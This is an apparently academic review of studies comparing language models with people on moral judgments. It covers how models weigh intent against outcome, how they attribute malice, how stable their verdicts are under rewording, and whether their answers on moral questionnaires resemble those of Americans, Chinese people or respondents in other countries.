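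In one trial, both contestants have a strength of 5. One makes a 20 percent effort and the other a 60 percent effort, so they produce forces of 1 and 3, which together are too little to lift a box that weighs 5. Here the lazier contestant also contributes less. But a contestant with a strength of 4 who makes a 100 percent effort would produce the same force as one with a strength of 8 who makes a 50 percent effort. A judge should treat these two differently if it looks at effort, but not if it looks at results.

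In an earlier experiment that used the same task, people assigned credit and blame according to how hard the contestants tried and how much harder they could have tried. Force explained most models' answers better than effort did. Models of all sizes gave credit for successful lifts much as people did, but the smaller ones assigned blame for failed lifts quite differently. Larger models came closer to people.

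Effort reflects what someone was trying to do and force is what came of it, so the models gave results more weight than people did. Effort differs from intent, though, since a lazy contestant doesn't necessarily want the team to lose. The ten models are also old, the newest being versions of GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

### How much malice do models see?

The stories in these experiments state what the agent knew or how hard the agent tried, but in everyday life people usually have to infer someone's motive. Models also infer motives differently from people. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) uses a story about a physician, Dr. Bauer, who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services that nobody provided. Bauer either keeps quiet, reports it within the clinic, goes to the authorities or goes to the press. On a six-point scale,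 participants rate 12 statements about Bauer's motives, which include duty, concern for others, self-interest and a wish to harm or embarrass the colleague.

The human ratings come from two earlier samples, of 125 and 742 people. These people appear to read German, judging by the characters' names and by Wu and Shi's use of a published English translation for a companion story. When Bauer reported the fraud, four Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, rated the wish to harm the colleague 0.08 to 1.71 points lower than people did, and concern for others 0.59 to 1.59 points higher. Gemma 4 12B, a small open model from Google, showed the same pattern.

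The companion story is about an insurance employee who discovers that colleagues have misled customers. When 201 people explained the employee's behavior in their own words, 8.5 to 16.3 percent mentioned a wish to harm, get back at or embarrass the colleagues, depending on what the employee did. Gemma mentioned such a wish in at most 1 percent of its answers. When Wu and Shi added a sentence that gave the employee a grudge, the figure rose to between 55 and 93 percent. When the added sentence was instead about moving an armchair, the figure was at most 7 percent. Gemma can evidently attribute malice, but it rarely does so unless the story gives a reason for it.

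One explanation is that the model represents the malice internally but has learned not to mention it. To test this, Wu and Shi trained probes on short texts that state a person's motive, then compared the probes' readings just before Gemma answered with the ratings it gave. For self-interest and the wish to harm, the two did not differ reliably, so there was no sign of hidden malice. For duty and concern for others, the ratings were well above the internal readings. When Bauer reported the fraud within the clinic, for example, duty had an internal reading of 0.69 and a rating of 1.18, on a scale where 0 marks texts that state the opposite motive and 1 marks texts that state the motive itself. The method works only for models whose activations researchers can read, so it can't explain why the Claude models gave similar ratings.

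If Grace believes the powder is poison, human readers assume that she wants to kill her friend. A model that draws this conclusion less readily might judge her failed attempt less harshly, even if it condemned malice as strongly as people do. Its milder judgment would look like a low weight on intent. Researchers can check whether the model made the inference by asking it what Grace wanted.

### Earlier tests with moral dilemmas

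The first large comparisons relied on dilemmas from psychology papers, in which the harm is usually foreseen and accepted. *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) collects 206 stories from 24 cognitive science papers. Of these, 144 are about whether someone or something caused an outcome, and 62 are about whether an act was morally permissible. The causation stories vary, among other things, whether the agent was aware. The permissibility stories vary factors such as whether the harm was inevitable and whether the agent used physical force, but they do not contrast accidents with deliberate harm.

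For each story, 25 people on a crowdsourcing platform answered yes or no. Nie and colleagues classed a story as ambiguous if between 40 and 60 percent of people said yes. GPT-4 matched people best, but put only 43 percent of the causal stories and 42 percent of the moral ones in the right class. People were split on 29 of the 62 moral stories, so a program that always answered "ambiguous" would have matched 47 percent of them. GPT-4 did better where people leaned one way. When given one story where most people said yes and one where most said no, it correctly told them apart about 74 percent of the time. Newer models agreed with people more often overall, but Nie and colleagues found that models still weighted the individual factors quite differently than people did.

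In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024), Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues had GPT-4 write new dilemmas from a template, so that each factor could vary separately. In one, an architect named Noor renovates a park, and residents temporarily lose the use of it. Closing the park is either a means of improving it or a side effect, and is either avoidable or bound to happen anyway because of a city order. Noor either renovates the park herself or fails to stop a colleague from doing it. Combining these three factors gives eight versions of each dilemma.

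The researchers recruited 100 people through Prolific, an online panel, to rate how permissible the act was and whether the agent intended the harm. When the harm was a means rather than a side effect, people rated it 0.19 points more intended and the act 0.09 points less permissible. Whether the harm was avoidable made a larger difference (0.33 points for intention and 0.24 for permissibility). Whether the agent acted or failed to prevent the harm made no clear difference. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 showed much the same pattern.

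In both models, however, ratings of intention correlated less strongly with ratings of permissibility than they did in people. The models may have given intent less weight in their verdicts, but the difference could also be a statistical side effect, because a correlation tends to shrink when one of the ratings hardly varies. The harm occurs in every version, so the data from Fränken and colleagues can't show how much the outcome would have mattered.

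### When only the outcome changes

The most informative evidence on outcomes comes from *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023), which repeated eight experiments with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2. Two come from Kneer and Skoczeń's research on hindsight bias and vary only whether a risky decision turns out badly. An experiment on deception varies the reasons for a lie. In one story, a doctor misleads a dying woman about her son's death, either to let her die in peace or because he doesn't want to spend time comforting her. A replication of Knobe's study tests how models infer intent. The other four experiments concern moral values, consent, causation and the interpretation of rules.

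In the first hindsight experiment, each participant saw one outcome. They estimated the risk, learned what had happened, then rated the risk again, along with the agent's recklessness, negligence, blame and deserved punishment. A bad outcome made people's ratings harsher by at most 0.83 standard deviations. The effects in GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 ranged from 1.43 to 5.97 standard deviations. Gemini Pro gave only 28 usable answers, which showed a reliable effect on its risk estimates but not on its blame or punishment ratings.

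In the second experiment, each participant saw both outcomes. People now rated the risk and the agent's negligence almost the same in the two cases, but they still assigned more blame and punishment when the outcome was bad. GPT-4 also assigned clearly more blame and punishment for the bad outcome, even though it put the risk at 50 percent for both outcomes in all 99 usable trials and rated the agent equally negligent. Perceived negligence can't account for this difference, so the outcome seems to have affected GPT-4's judgments of blame directly.

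The other models were less like people. In Claude 2.1, seeing both outcomes reduced the outcome's effect on negligence from 5.77 to 1.73 standard deviations, but increased its effect on blame from 4.47 to 6.37 and on punishment from 2.86 to 5.62. Llama 2 became more sensitive to the outcome on nearly every question. None of the agents meant any harm, so the results don't show whether the models would also judge murder more harshly than attempted murder.

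### Exaggerated effects, missing disagreement

An effect of nearly six standard deviations may partly reflect how little the answers vary, because the measure divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation of the individual answers. If a bad outcome raises average blame by one point, the effect is 0.5 when the answers have a standard deviation of 2, but 4 when the standard deviation is 0.25.

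Models' answers vary less than people's, with an average standard deviation of 0.88 against 1.62 in the first hindsight experiment. With the models' smaller spread, people's largest effect size of 0.83 would have been about 1.5. Many of the models' effects were much larger than that, so their averages probably also moved further than people's, unless their answers to those questions were unusually uniform.

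Almeida and colleagues call this uniformity a "correct answer" effect, because models often answer a contested moral question as if it had one right answer. On Knobe's story, for instance, 82 percent of people said that the agent had harmed the environment intentionally, while three of the four models said so every time, even though the researchers had set them to produce fairly random output to get more variety. In the experiment on interpreting rules, however, the models' answers varied almost as much as those of the 127 students in a law course at an Irish university (standard deviations of 1.36 for the models and 1.58 for the students).

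A hundred answers from one model are therefore more like one person answering a hundred times than a survey of a hundred people. The intent share has the advantage of using only the averages, so a narrow spread doesn't change it.

Extreme average ratings can distort the intent share, however. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study that compared GPT-4o and an older OpenAI model with 940 people, who judged 60 good, bad and neutral situations. The models' ratings correlated highly with people's but differed clearly in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate bad acts as worse than people did, and good and neutral acts as better. Suppose judge A from the first table, who gave intended harm a 9 and attempted harm an 8, raised both ratings to the maximum of 10. The death would no longer make a difference when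 Grace meant harm, and the intent share would rise from 0.75 to 0.83, although the judge may not care more about intent.

### How far does rewording move a verdict?

All these comparisons assume that a model would give roughly the same verdict if the wording changed slightly. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested this with 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B decided who was at fault in the original posts and in edited versions that kept the same conflict.

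Trivial edits, such as changing the weather in a story, altered 7.5 percent of verdicts. That is little more than noise, since 4 to 13 percent of verdicts changed when the models judged the identical text again. Retelling the story from a different point of view, without the forum's usual phrases, altered 24.3 percent. The format of the instructions mattered even more. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for the explanation before the verdict, or moved the instructions elsewhere in the prompt, verdicts across the structured formats agreed only 67.6 percent of the time. They measured this on a sample with equal numbers of each main verdict, which may contain more difficult cases than the forum does. Verdicts that blamed nobody were the least stable. Accidents in which the agent took every precaution would presumably get such verdicts, so judgments of them may be especially sensitive to wording.

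*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) found that GPT-4o's answers to the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills fewer people, depended heavily on the wording of the question. Asked "Should I pull the lever?", GPT-4o said yes 14 percent of the time. Asked whether pulling it was morally permissible, it said yes 99 percent of the time. Most of its answers to the first question were refusals or evasions, so the 14 percent mostly reflects a reluctance to give advice. When saving people required pushing someone off a bridge, GPT-4o almost never said yes, whatever the wording. The same model version had also answered an identical trolley prompt differently nine days earlier, saying yes 30 percent of the time.

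The way a question describes doing nothing can also affect a model's answer. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared four models with 285 people from a representative US sample. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models' answers favored inaction more strongly than people's did, and rephrasing a question could reverse the models' advice.

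Models can also fail to react when a change in wording matters. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) greatly altered the meaning of 30 short descriptions of good and bad acts by changing a word or two, sometimes a single letter. The table shows average ratings from people and from GPT-4o-mini for four of the acts, with negative numbers meaning immoral.

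| Original act | Changed to | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Closing the elevator on an elderly neighbor | on an elderly mosquito | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Breaking a wounded fighter's hand for information | taking his hand | −2.30 → −1.16 | −3.94 → −2.59 |
| Paying debts before buying things for oneself | before buying food for one's children | 2.56 → −0.32 | 3.70 → 3.81 |

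The beard example is a small test of intent, because the act stays the same and only its purpose changes, from humiliation to grooming. People's ratings rose by 3.42 points and the model's by 0.08. Schröder and colleagues argue that a model responds to how closely a text resembles those in its training data, and that two sentences can look alike but mean very different things. The model did react to the change from breaking a hand to taking it, though, so some small edits do affect its ratings. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and larger or newer ones may distinguish such sentences better.

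The four-version design is partly protected from these problems because all four versions can share the same narrator, question and instructions. If a different format makes every rating one point harsher, the intent effect and the outcome effect stay the same. But if the format affects accidents more than deliberate harm, as the instability of no-blame verdicts suggests it might, the intent share will change. Researchers would therefore need to repeat all four versions with several wordings, and ideally on several days.

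### What the comparisons can say about culture

We can learn little about culture from the human samples in these studies. Cheung and colleagues' participants represent the United States, the students who interpreted rules attended an Irish university, and Wu and Shi's comparison group probably read German. Yu and colleagues used both Chinese and English, but two experts can't represent any country's public. The other studies mostly describe participants by how they were recruited, for example through Prolific, or reuse data from earlier experiments. They treat all participants as one group.

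When a model is compared with only one group of people, a gap between them has several possible explanations. The Claude models may attribute less malice to a whistleblower than German readers do because Anthropic trained them to be charitable, because English-language texts portray whistleblowers differently, or because people everywhere infer malice more readily than models do. Agreement is also ambiguous. GPT-4 and the people on Prolific both judged harm more severely when it was a means to an end, but that would make GPT-4's judgment distinctly Western only if people elsewhere judged such harm differently. Testing for the influence of culture requires comparing a model's answers with those of at least two groups known to weigh intent differently, such as the Yasawans and the Indo-Fijians, on the same questions.

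## Whose answers do language models resemble on moral questionnaires?

Researchers have compared language models with people from dozens of countries, but they used questionnaires rather than stories about accidents and failed attempts. The questions cover general values or kinds of act, such as divorce, and do not vary what someone meant to do. The answers can therefore show whose moral views a model resembles, but not how it weighs intent.

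### What the questionnaires ask

Most of this research uses one of two questionnaires. One is the Moral Foundations Questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2), which has 36 statements about six values: care, equality, proportionality (people getting what they have earned), loyalty, authority and purity. One of the loyalty statements is "I think children should be taught to be loyal to their country." People rate each statement from 1 (doesn't describe them at all) to 5 (describes them extremely well).

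The World Values Survey (WVS) is much longer, and researchers have repeated it since 1981 in more than 100 countries. Studies of models mostly use its 19 ethics questions, which ask how justifiable an act is, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The acts include divorce, casual sex, cheating on taxes, taking a bribe and terrorism.

A researcher can ask a model for its own answers ("How justifiable is divorce?") or ask it to estimate other people's ("How justifiable do Nigerians think divorce is?"). Reports on this research often conflate the two tasks, even though success at one is little evidence of success at the other. A well-read American, for example, might give typically American answers and still know quite accurately what Nigerians think.

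### Turning answers into a similarity score

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest study of models' own answers. To see how the study scores them, suppose a model and two people, Mia and Tom, rate three acts on the WVS scale.

| | Divorce | Casual sex | Death penalty | Standardized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 8 | 6 | 4 | 1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| Mia | 6 | 6 | 3 | 0.71, 0.71, −1.41 |
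| Tom | 5 | 2 | 8 | 0, −1.22, 1.22 |

Standardizing Mia's answers means subtracting her average (5) from each and dividing the result by the standard deviation of her answers (1.41). Her three standardized answers form a vector, or an arrow in three-dimensional space. The similarity between Mia and the model is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which equals the sum of the products of matching entries divided by the product of the arrows' lengths. The model's similarity is 0.87 with Mia and −0.50 with Tom. With the full questionnaires, the arrows have 36 or 19 dimensions, but the calculation is the same.

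A cosine of 1 means two sets of answers rise and fall together exactly, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposites. After standardizing, the cosine is identical to the ordinary correlation coefficient. Without standardizing, Mia would score 0.99 and Tom 0.81, because ratings are all positive numbers and the arrows would point in roughly the same direction whatever people thought. The drawback of standardizing is that the score doesn't reflect how strict or lenient someone is overall, so a model that rated every act two points lower would get the same cosines.

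### Chinese models, American answers

Haslett and colleagues tested ten models from American companies, such as GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and ten from Chinese companies, such as DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2. Each model answered both questionnaires in English and in Chinese. The researchers told it that it was Chinese, told it that it was American, or didn't mention nationality. They averaged 20 runs for each combination and compared the results with the individual answers of 517 Chinese and 515 American people for the MFQ-2, and 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American people for the WVS.

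On both questionnaires, the models' answers were more like Americans' answers than Chinese people's. When the instructions didn't mention nationality, the average cosine similarity on the WVS was 0.30 higher with Americans than with Chinese people. A model's country of origin changed that gap by only 0.03, which implies gaps of about 0.285 for Chinese models and 0.315 for American ones. On the MFQ-2, the gap was about 0.175, and origin made no detectable difference. The comparison favored the Chinese side because Haslett and colleagues matched languages, comparing Chinese people with the answers that models gave in Chinese.

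The WVS figure of 0.30 is based on 15 models because five others, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4o, declined to answer at least one question, such as whether abortion is justifiable, in all 20 runs. Some of the five answered when the instructions gave them a nationality.

Haslett and colleagues then removed parts of each questionnaire to see which ones produced the gap. Removing the care statements from the MFQ-2 shrank its gap by 0.056, about a third. Americans and models rated these statements higher than any others, while the Chinese participants gave them only average ratings. Removing either the authority or the loyalty statements widened the gap slightly.

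No single WVS question accounted for more than about a tenth of the gap. The questions that contributed most were about homosexuality and casual sex, which Chinese participants considered less justifiable than Americans and models did, and about beating children and claiming government benefits dishonestly, which they considered more justifiable. The Chinese models were, if anything, slightly more accepting of homosexuality than the American models.

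Haslett and colleagues can only speculate about the causes, since companies keep their training data secret. About half of the text on the web is in English. Chinese companies may also have trained their models partly on the output of American models, as OpenAI alleges DeepSeek did. And developers usually train models to be harmless, which is close to what the care statements measure.

### An average that fits the wrong people

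Readers should be cautious because Haslett and colleagues found that the average answers of Chinese participants in the MFQ-2 data were slightly more similar to the answers of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese participants.

A model can score lower with one group because people in that group differ more from one another or answer less consistently, which makes each of them a poor match for any average, including their own group's. If this was true of the Chinese participants, a model would score lower with them even if it had no American leaning, and part of the 0.175 would not reflect shared values.

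It probably isn't the whole explanation, because Haslett and colleagues found that each of the 20 models leaned toward Americans substantially more than the Chinese average did. The problem doesn't arise on the WVS, where the Chinese average was closer to Chinese individuals, as expected. The WVS result is therefore the more trustworthy of the two, even though it covers fewer models.

### Asking in Chinese, or telling the model it is Chinese

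The table shows how much the average cosine rose when the questionnaire's language, the persona or the model's origin matched the nationality of the people in the comparison.

| What matched | MFQ-2 | WVS |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.017 | 0.042 |
| Persona | 0.014 | 0.038 |
| Model's country of origin | 0.004 | 0.008 |

All six effects are statistically significant, which isn't surprising with thousands of participants. Haslett and colleagues conclude that language and persona reduce the American leaning only slightly.

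The coefficients slightly understate the effect, though. Switching to Chinese makes a model's answers more like those of Chinese people and less like those of Americans, so the gap between the two similarities changes by twice the number in the table. On the WVS, switching from English with an American persona to Chinese with a Chinese persona should reduce the gap by about 0.16, from roughly 0.38 to 0.22. That is a noticeable change, but it still leaves the models' answers clearly closer to those of Americans.

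Combining a matching persona with a model from the same country gave no consistent added benefit. On the MFQ-2, a matching persona helped more in models from the same country, but on the WVS it helped slightly more in models from the other country, so a Chinese persona helped American models a little more than Chinese ones.

The language of a question can also change a model's answers without bringing them closer to those of the people who speak it. In *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, Han and Liu asked four models 260 World Values Survey questions in English and Chinese, and found that the answers clustered by language more than by model. This is compatible with Haslett and colleagues' result, because Han and Liu compared models' answers with one another, while Haslett and colleagues compared them with people's.

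### More than two countries

Haslett and colleagues compared only two countries, so they could establish that models are closer to Americans than to Chinese people, but not that they resemble Americans most. An older study, *Which Humans?* (2023) by the psychologist Mohammad Atari and colleagues, is better suited to that question because it compared the WVS answers of OpenAI's GPT with those of people in dozens of countries. MacAndrew (2026) recounts in *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?* that GPT's answers were closest to those of Western societies. Haslett and colleagues summarize the study as finding greater similarity for countries culturally closer to the United States.

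In July 2026, The Economist repeated the exercise with 25 recent models. Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026) quotes the article at length. The Economist placed each model on a map of the world's cultures. One axis runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other runs from an emphasis on economic and physical security to an emphasis on personal freedom, or "self-expression". Most models landed in the secular, self-expressive corner, where the Western democracies are, but generally further into it than those countries. A model may therefore be closer to Americans than to any other population on such a map and still be some distance from them.

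The models also differed widely from one another. Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, was as self-expressive as the rest but much more traditional. Tunguz (2026), a technology investor, points out from the same chart that a model's maker is a poor guide to its position. GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 were almost in the same place, while DeepSeek R1 and the newer DeepSeek V4 Flash were at opposite ends of the models' range on the secular axis.

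This spread is compatible with the uniform result of Haslett and colleagues, because two models can disagree a great deal and both be closer to Americans than to Chinese people. The map is also based on questions outside ethics, such as how important God is to people and how proud they are of their country.

A model's origin seems to matter more on openly political questions. Dolan (2026), in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, describes research that linked models' ideologies to those of the companies and countries that made them. When The Economist asked models about Taiwan's independence, the Chinese model disagreed strongly with the idea, while others did not.

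Training text can also shift a model's answers a long way. The Economist included Talkie, a model trained only on writing from before 1931. Its answers rated God as extremely important, expressed great pride in British citizenship and showed more faith in law and order than those of any of the recent models. Mainstream models have not always leaned toward care either. *AI Psychometrics* gave the original Moral Foundations Questionnaire to an earlier generation of models, and across the models tested, scores for authority, loyalty and purity were higher than those of politically moderate Americans.

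The format of the questions may also affect these results, as it did the verdicts on Reddit posts. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' choices in moral dilemmas changed when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)". Haslett and colleagues ran every question 20 times, which averages out random variation but not any effect of the one format they used. The models leaned a similar way on two quite different questionnaires, which is some reassurance.

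### Guessing the values of 48 countries

*Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, by Aliah Zewail, Alexandra Figueroa, Jesse Graham and Atari (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026), is the largest test of how well models estimate other people's values. The final version compares models with 90,802 people in 48 countries. A conference summary by Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (2026), gives the same number of people, while an earlier preprint gave 93,198.

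*Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each country would respond to the MFQ-2. They repeated every question ten times, for a total of 103,680 answers. They adjusted the human data to match each country's age and sex distribution, and ran similar tests on Llama and Gemini models.

The GPT models overestimated how strongly people endorse some values, especially care, and underestimated this for others, especially purity. They overestimated overall endorsement of moral values in countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Their estimates were least accurate for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa.

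Zewail and colleagues measured overall error with the Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared errors on the six values. Unlike the standardized cosine, it captures errors in the overall level of the ratings. If a model's estimates for a country are all exactly half a point too low, the distance is 1.22 (the square root of 6 × 0.25), but the cosine is 1. The method of Haslett and colleagues therefore could not have detected that models underrate moral concern in Nigeria or Morocco, because that finding is about the overall level.

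The overall level of survey answers is also the result most easily distorted by differences in how people use a rating scale, a problem McNamara and colleagues warned about in their Fijian study. In some countries, people may choose high numbers for almost everything. If a model's estimates for those countries are too low, they may be wrong only about how people fill in questionnaires, not about what people value. But differences in scale use can't explain why the models' estimates are too high for care and too low for purity, because they would push both in the same direction.

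Models endorse care strongly when they answer for themselves, and they also attribute more of it to other people than those people report. They overestimate possibly because they fill gaps in their knowledge of a country with something like their own answers, though neither study tested this.

Zewail and colleagues also tested whether using English had caused this result. They surveyed another 4,666 people in local languages across nine countries, including Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, and questioned the models in the same languages. The models still underestimated the values of non-Western populations. A different questionnaire, which treats morality as a set of strategies for cooperation and has data from 63 countries, produced the same pattern. One remaining weakness is that the main sample was recruited online, so the participants may be more educated and more connected to the rest of the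 world than their compatriots.

Some of the error may come from asking models for a single number. *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (2026) found that models reproduced the range of human moral judgments better when the prompt asked for standard deviations and for the proportion of people who would choose each response. The same models were poor at estimating their own error.

### Correlations with the WVS and Pew surveys

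*Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) compared models' estimates with answers to the WVS ethics questions and a 2013 Pew Research Center survey, which asked people in 39 countries whether eight kinds of behavior were morally acceptable. For most models, the score was how much more probable a sentence such as "People in Egypt believe divorce is always justifiable" was, according to the model, than the same sentence with "never justifiable", averaged over five pairs of opposites. Since OpenAI's interface did not reveal those probabilities, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini rated each act directly on a scale from −1 to 1. The table shows how a few of the roughly 20 models correlated with the surveys.

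| Model | WVS | Pew |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 9B | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| Llama 2 70B | −0.33 | −0.60 |
| Qwen 0.5B | −0.41 | 0.03 |

Comparing the probabilities of two sentences is probably a poor way to find out what these models have learned, so the negative correlations may not mean that some models have public opinion backwards. A later study, *EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025), tested Llama 3.3 70B again with nearly the same pairs of opposites and found a correlation with the WVS of 0.66 instead of 0.04. When the model had to recall the country's norms, reason about them and then give a number, the correlation rose to 0.75, and to 0.88 for Pew. A low score in this kind of study can therefore reflect the scoring method as much as the model.

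With the same step-by-step prompt, Claude 3 Opus had the highest correlation with the WVS of the 20 models in *EvalMORAAL*, at 0.90. GPT-4o reached 0.89, and o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, had the lowest correlation, at 0.67.

Even a correlation of 0.90 doesn't prove that a model captures how countries differ, because Mohammadi and colleagues calculated it across all combinations of country and topic, and much of the variation in such data is between topics. Suppose the surveys gave these averages for two invented countries, on a scale from −1 (never justifiable) to 1 (always justifiable).

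| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorism | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Divorce | 0.3 | −0.3 |

A model that always answered −0.9 for terrorism and 0 for divorce, whatever the country, would have a correlation of 0.90 with these figures but would miss the only difference between the two countries. Testing knowledge of culture would require correlating the scores across countries for one topic at a time.

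Averaged over all 20 models, the correlation was 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for the others, and it was weakest in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and the Middle East. Zewail and colleagues found the largest errors in two of these three regions, using a different questionnaire and measure. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) likewise found the best fit for WEIRD countries when they compared one model's answers in several languages with the WVS and its European counterpart.

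Small, older models seem to barely distinguish between countries. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) tested five models with fewer than a billion parameters each, including two versions of GPT-2. The variance of their scores on the WVS questions was between 0.004 and 0.021, compared with 0.075 in the survey. Each model score is a difference between two sentence probabilities, which is not on the same scale as a survey answer, so it means little that the models also appeared to rate the acts as far more acceptable than people did.

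The way these studies treat missing answers also adds some error. In the two studies that relied mainly on sentence probabilities, the researchers counted "don't know" and similar responses to the WVS as 0 on a scale that starts at 1. Somebody with no opinion on homosexuality thus counts as condemning it more strongly than somebody who says it is never justifiable. *EvalMORAAL* places missing answers at the middle of the scale, which makes countries with many of them look more moderate than they are.

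Attitudes to violence were among the hardest for models to estimate. In *EvalMORAAL*, even the three best models were off by an average of 0.37 or more for terrorism, political violence and wife beating, compared with 0.17 for drinking alcohol. Across all 20 models, the average score was −0.91 for terrorism and −0.87 for wife beating. Because the scale ends at −1, errors this large mean the survey averages were mostly milder than the models' estimates. Placing missing answers at the middle of the scale would explain some of this gap. The rest would fit the finding from Ohio State University that ChatGPT tends to rate bad acts as worse than people do.

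## Do models weigh intent the way Western people do?

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether language models weigh intent the way Western people do. Such a test would give the same vignettes about intent and outcome to models and to people from several societies. The stories that Barrett and colleagues used in ten societies would be an obvious choice, but no published model study appears to use them.

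### The nearest studies

Of the studies relevant to this question, *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) has the widest range of human data. It tested 19 models in more than 100 languages and compared their answers with those of people from over 200 countries. In each dilemma, a self-driving car must kill one of two groups, which differ in size or in traits such as age, gender, fitness and social status. The answers show whom models and people would spare. They can't show how much intent counts, because none of the dilemmas involves an intent to harm and somebody dies whichever group is spared.

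Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) took more care over the stories in *MET*, adapting English dilemmas into Chinese, Hindi, Korean, Malay and Spanish. They replaced details such as American companies with local equivalents, and native speakers checked the results. One of the English stories involves an honest mistake. An Oregon fire chief thought that off-duty firefighters could keep the wood from trees they had cut down, and an ethics commission ruled that he should have known better. The model must say whether punishing him is acceptable to a character who values both public ethics and forgiveness. The right answer follows from the character's description, so the test measures whether a model can apply a given set of values and doesn't compare the model with people in Korea or Malaysia.

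Other studies lack either the human ratings or the right task. In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, Powdthavee (2026) had six models rate acts such as bribery and tax evasion in nine languages, but compared the results with indices of corruption, rule of law and press freedom. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) asked GPT-4o and Gemini for the morals of stories. The models' answers resembled people's but varied much less across languages. Yu and colleagues asked about blame in Chinese and English, but they expected intention and foreknowledge to increase blame in both languages. Societies mostly agree that these factors increase blame but differ in how much.

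The tools researchers favor help explain the gap. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, describes many studies that use questionnaires and other instruments from moral foundations theory. These instruments were designed to measure which values people hold.

### From questionnaires to intent

Without a direct test, the case that models weigh intent as Westerners do rests on an inference:

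1. Models answer moral questionnaires more like Western people than like other people.
2. Western people give intent more weight than other people do.
3. Therefore, models give intent about as much weight as Western people do.

The claim about questionnaires is fairly well supported. Haslett and colleagues found that models' answers were closer to Americans' than to Chinese people's, and Vicario and colleagues found the best fit for WEIRD countries. But models' answers can be closer to Americans' than to Chinese people's and still differ greatly from Americans'.

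The claim about Western people has much less evidence behind it. In the ten-society study, intent mattered most in Los Angeles and the Ukrainian village of Storozhnitsa, which had only 67 participants between them. A heavy weight on intent is therefore not limited to cities or English speakers. It isn't limited to the West either, since the Indo-Fijians in the study by McNamara and colleagues had the same intent share for badness as North Americans, 0.67. A model score of 0.67 would not show which of the two groups the model resembled.

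The most detailed questionnaire study compares models with Americans and Chinese people, but no study described so far gives an intent share for China. So even if models' values are much more American than Chinese, we don't know how that should affect their judgments of accidents.

The conclusion wouldn't follow even if both premises were true, because the questionnaires don't vary intent or outcome. Judges A and B, who rated Grace's poisoned coffee differently in the first table, could give identical answers about divorce, bribery and loyalty to one's country. Drawing a conclusion about intent would require evidence that some value the questionnaires measure correlates with how heavily a judge weighs intent.

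Communal values might help explain why some societies weigh intent less than others. McNamara and colleagues cite several studies in which societies that emphasize such values focused less on intent, but their own Indo-Fijian participants are an exception. The models' American leaning also comes more from the MFQ-2's statements about care than from those about loyalty and authority, which are its closest measures of communal values. Caring a lot about harm could make a judge harsher on failed attempts, on accidents or on both.

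Models plausibly learn to weigh intent from English text, but intent doesn't carry the same weight throughout that text. Kupfer and colleagues point out that Anglo-American criminal law usually requires a guilty state of mind, while contract law generally holds people liable for a breach whatever they intended. Owners of dangerous animals and makers of faulty products can also be liable for harm they didn't intend. A model could learn from such text to consider intent in some cases and ignore it in others, as people do.

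The few experiments close to this question also suggest that models don't simply reproduce the judgments of the people they are compared with. In the kidney study by Hosseini and colleagues, people's average ratings differed by at most 0.61 points on a seven-point scale depending on whether the patient had known the risks of an unhealthy habit. Models' ratings changed far more, and the models treated patients who had received bad advice almost like patients who had no access to information. In the hindsight experiments, most of the models also reacted more strongly than people to a bad outcome. If knowledge and outcome both affect models' judgments more than people's, the models' intent share could be higher than Westerners', lower or the same.

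### Is purity the missing link?

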